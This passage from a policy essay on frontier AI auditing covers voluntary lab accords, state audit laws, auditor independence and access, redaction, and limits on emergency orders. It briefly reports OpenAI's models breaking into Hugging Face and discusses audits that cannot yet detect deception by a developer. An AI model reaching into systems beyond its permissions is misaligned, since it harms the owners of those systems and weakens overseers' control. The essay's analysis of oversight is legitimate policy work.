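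The companies later agreed to hire their auditors by 31 December (Stan, 2026, *AI labs agree to hire external safety auditors by 31 December*). The companies are also due to have minimum internal standards by the end of January, and aim to hold a board committee meeting by then. There is no deadline for the auditors to finish, so a company could meet the December deadline just by signing a contract with an auditor.

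In Bovens's terms, the accord makes each company's own board its forum. Directors can question and dismiss executives, but they also owe duties to shareholders, who gain from sales. The auditors have been asked to check whether safety controls work, but not whether a developer treats applicants fairly, and not to audit the government's own choices.

Officials could still put pressure on a company that fell short. The accord's task force began 120 days of work on 15 October and plans a system for companies to report breaches and jailbreaks to the government. Its leaders warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Trump’s AI task force starts work*), but they discussed no new laws or rules at their first meeting. A company can't tell what the punishment would be, or whether officials would punish a favoured competitor for the same failure.

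State laws are firmer than voluntary arrangements. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the conservative American Enterprise Institute, compares the laws of California, New York and Illinois, which cover transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports. Illinois also requires large frontier developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028. Its law is the first state law to do so, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, a July 2026 note from the law firm Morrison Foerster. Under a law like this, a developer that drops an auditor it dislikes has to find another, which it need not do when audits are voluntary. The first audits are still more than a year away, and they too concern safety.

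In a September letter to Senate leaders, ARI (2026) and other groups, including Consumer Reports, Common Cause and the Institute for Family Studies, urged Congress to go further. They asked for mandatory independent audits and government-set safety standards, and wanted states to remain free to pass stronger laws. The groups already favoured strict rules, but their point that voluntary commitments reach "only as far as tech companies will allow" is sound.

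### Who pays the auditor, and what she gets to see

Auditors are independent only if they can report bad news without putting their business at risk. Anthropic's draft would let developers pay their evaluators as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. That removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but an auditor who hopes to be hired again next year still has a reason to be lenient. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that auditors disclose their financial ties, that standard terms stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, and that people wait before moving between audit firms and developers. It also calls for other ways of paying auditors, and for a body to accredit and discipline them like the one that oversees American financial auditors.

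Government testers don't depend on the developers they assess for payment. The Institute for Security and Technology thinks that because there are only about five frontier developers, a government-run assessment could be faster and more independent than a new private auditing industry. It also warns that any approval requirement would be only as strong as the testing agency's capacity. Andrew Freedman, who runs the nonprofit Fathom, instead calls for a "competitive market of independent verifiers" in a statement published by Capitol Releases. Competition could produce more auditors quickly, but it might also reward the least demanding ones if developers choose among them.

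Government evaluators can't independently audit a list that the government helped to draw up. The Government Accountability Office, which works for Congress, would be a more natural auditor of the White House process. It already has staff who can see classified material, and its investigators know how to test licensing systems, having used a fake company to test one in 2007.

Outside reviewers need access to information as much as they need independence. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, three outside researchers had six days at OpenAI's offices to investigate. According to Goyal, Cen and Ho's *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026), the researchers could consider only seven questions agreed in advance and couldn't query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact anything non-public from their report. The incident also didn't trigger California's reporting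 rules, because they define a critical safety incident narrowly. FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* found that the federal draft behind FRONTIER used a broader definition in one respect, because it didn't require actual harm.

Goyal and colleagues also ran experiments on what auditors need. In one, they trained 1,650 small classifiers and had a neural network act as the auditor, estimating how differently each classifier treated two groups. Seeing more of a classifier's decisions, and having more computing power to analyse them, helped the auditor more than seeing the classifier's internal workings. An admissions auditor has a similar question to answer about the gatekeeper, so she may need many files more than a detailed look at the vetting software.

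In another experiment, where a dishonest developer sometimes replaced a classifier's real answer with its answer to a different input, access to the classifier's internal workings was decisive. In an audit of admissions, a developer could similarly mislead the auditor by choosing which files to show her. She can reduce this risk by drawing her sample from the original log of applications. The experiments used small classifiers, and the fairness test used artificial data, so the comparison with a vetting office is only suggestive.

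Brundage and colleagues rate audits on four levels. At the first, which they consider the best of current practice, auditors still rely heavily on what the company tells them. Auditors could rule out serious deception only at the fourth level, and nobody can yet carry out an audit at the third or fourth. Readers should probably treat whatever the new auditors report in 2027 as a check that assumes the company is mostly honest.

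### Publishing what auditors find

Developers, advocates and lawmakers disagree about how much of an audit the public should see. A bipartisan bill would make audits compulsory, and Patrick Hedger of the industry group NetChoice said its "aggressive auditing regime" could put trade secrets at risk, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. The coalition that wrote to the Senate wanted transparent evaluations. As Mascellino describes the accord, auditors report to the board committee, and publication isn't one of the four layers.

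Brundage and colleagues suggest a compromise: giving the full report to the board, executives and in some cases regulators, and a summary or redacted version to the public. July's FRONTIER Act has much the same arrangement. Under the Act, developers could also redact their own reports on new models to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, among other things. These are all good reasons to withhold information, but together they are broad enough to justify withholding almost anything embarrassing about a model that finds software flaws.

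The company under audit should not have the final say on redactions. The auditor could mark each cut with the reason for it, and a regulator could restore text that the company had no good reason to hide. An audit of who is granted access needs much less redaction, because the number of appeals and the share that succeeded would not help an attacker break into a power station.

### When openness would help attackers or cost time

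Officials and developers object that publication could help attackers and that procedure could slow an emergency response. Both objections are partly right. Thieves could use a public list of Mythos users, and an explanation of how a jailbreak works could spread it. If officials had to win a court case before acting, a dangerous model might stay online for weeks.

The first objection applies to some tests much more than others. A gatekeeper can publish its criteria without revealing how it spots forged documents. It can give a rejected applicant a short reason and let an independent reviewer see the rest. Deciding whether to publish names is harder, since outsiders need them to notice favouritism. A gatekeeper could publish totals by type of organisation straight away and most of the names six months later, after members have had time to patch and a newer model has come out.

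Delayed publication would be useless in the party-committee case because the election would be over. Officials could instead show the complete list immediately to congressional leaders from both parties, as presidents already do for covert operations under American law. A Democratic leader would notice that only the Republican committee was on it. If the list were classified, she couldn't announce this, but she could object in private and threaten to hold up funding or appointments. This would put less pressure on officials than a public scandal, but it is more than anyone can do about the list now.

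Judges can also review secret evidence. In 2012 President Obama ordered Ralls, a Chinese-owned company, to sell its wind farms near a Navy site in Oregon. A federal appeals court ruled in 2014 that the government could withhold the classified evidence but should first have given Ralls notice, the unclassified evidence and a chance to reply. A developer in Anthropic's position in June could ask for the same treatment. Anthropic's engineers might have learned from even an unclassified summary whether to fix a filter or look for a stolen account.

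If a case depends on classified evidence, British courts sometimes appoint a *special advocate*, a lawyer with a security clearance who sees the secret material and argues for the party who can't. After reading it, she generally can't discuss the case with that party, so she may miss an innocent explanation that the party would have spotted. This is still better than a court hearing only the government's side. The American court that approves intelligence surveillance in secret rejected 11 of about 34,000 requests between 1979 and 2012. Officials changed or withdrew others after judges raised concerns, but the low number of rejections is still some evidence that a closed court needs someone assigned to argue against the government.

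The objection about speed is weaker, because most of the tests apply after the decision. Officials could have cut off Fable 5 on a Friday evening and written down their reasons the following week. The greater risk is that emergency orders outlast the emergency. American federal courts guard against this with a time limit. A judge can issue a temporary restraining order without hearing from the other side, but the order expires after 14 days unless she extends it for good reason or the other side agrees to an extension.

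Under a similar 14-day limit, the order of 12 June would have expired on 26 June, the day Lutnick let Mythos 5 return to organisations on his list. He would have had to show a judge some evidence to keep Fable 5 offline for the remaining four days. Some dangers, such as a suspected theft of the model's weights, might take longer than 14 days to investigate, and officials could then ask for an extension. They could also try to avoid the limit by reissuing the order each time it expired, so a law would have to require new evidence for a second order on the same grounds.
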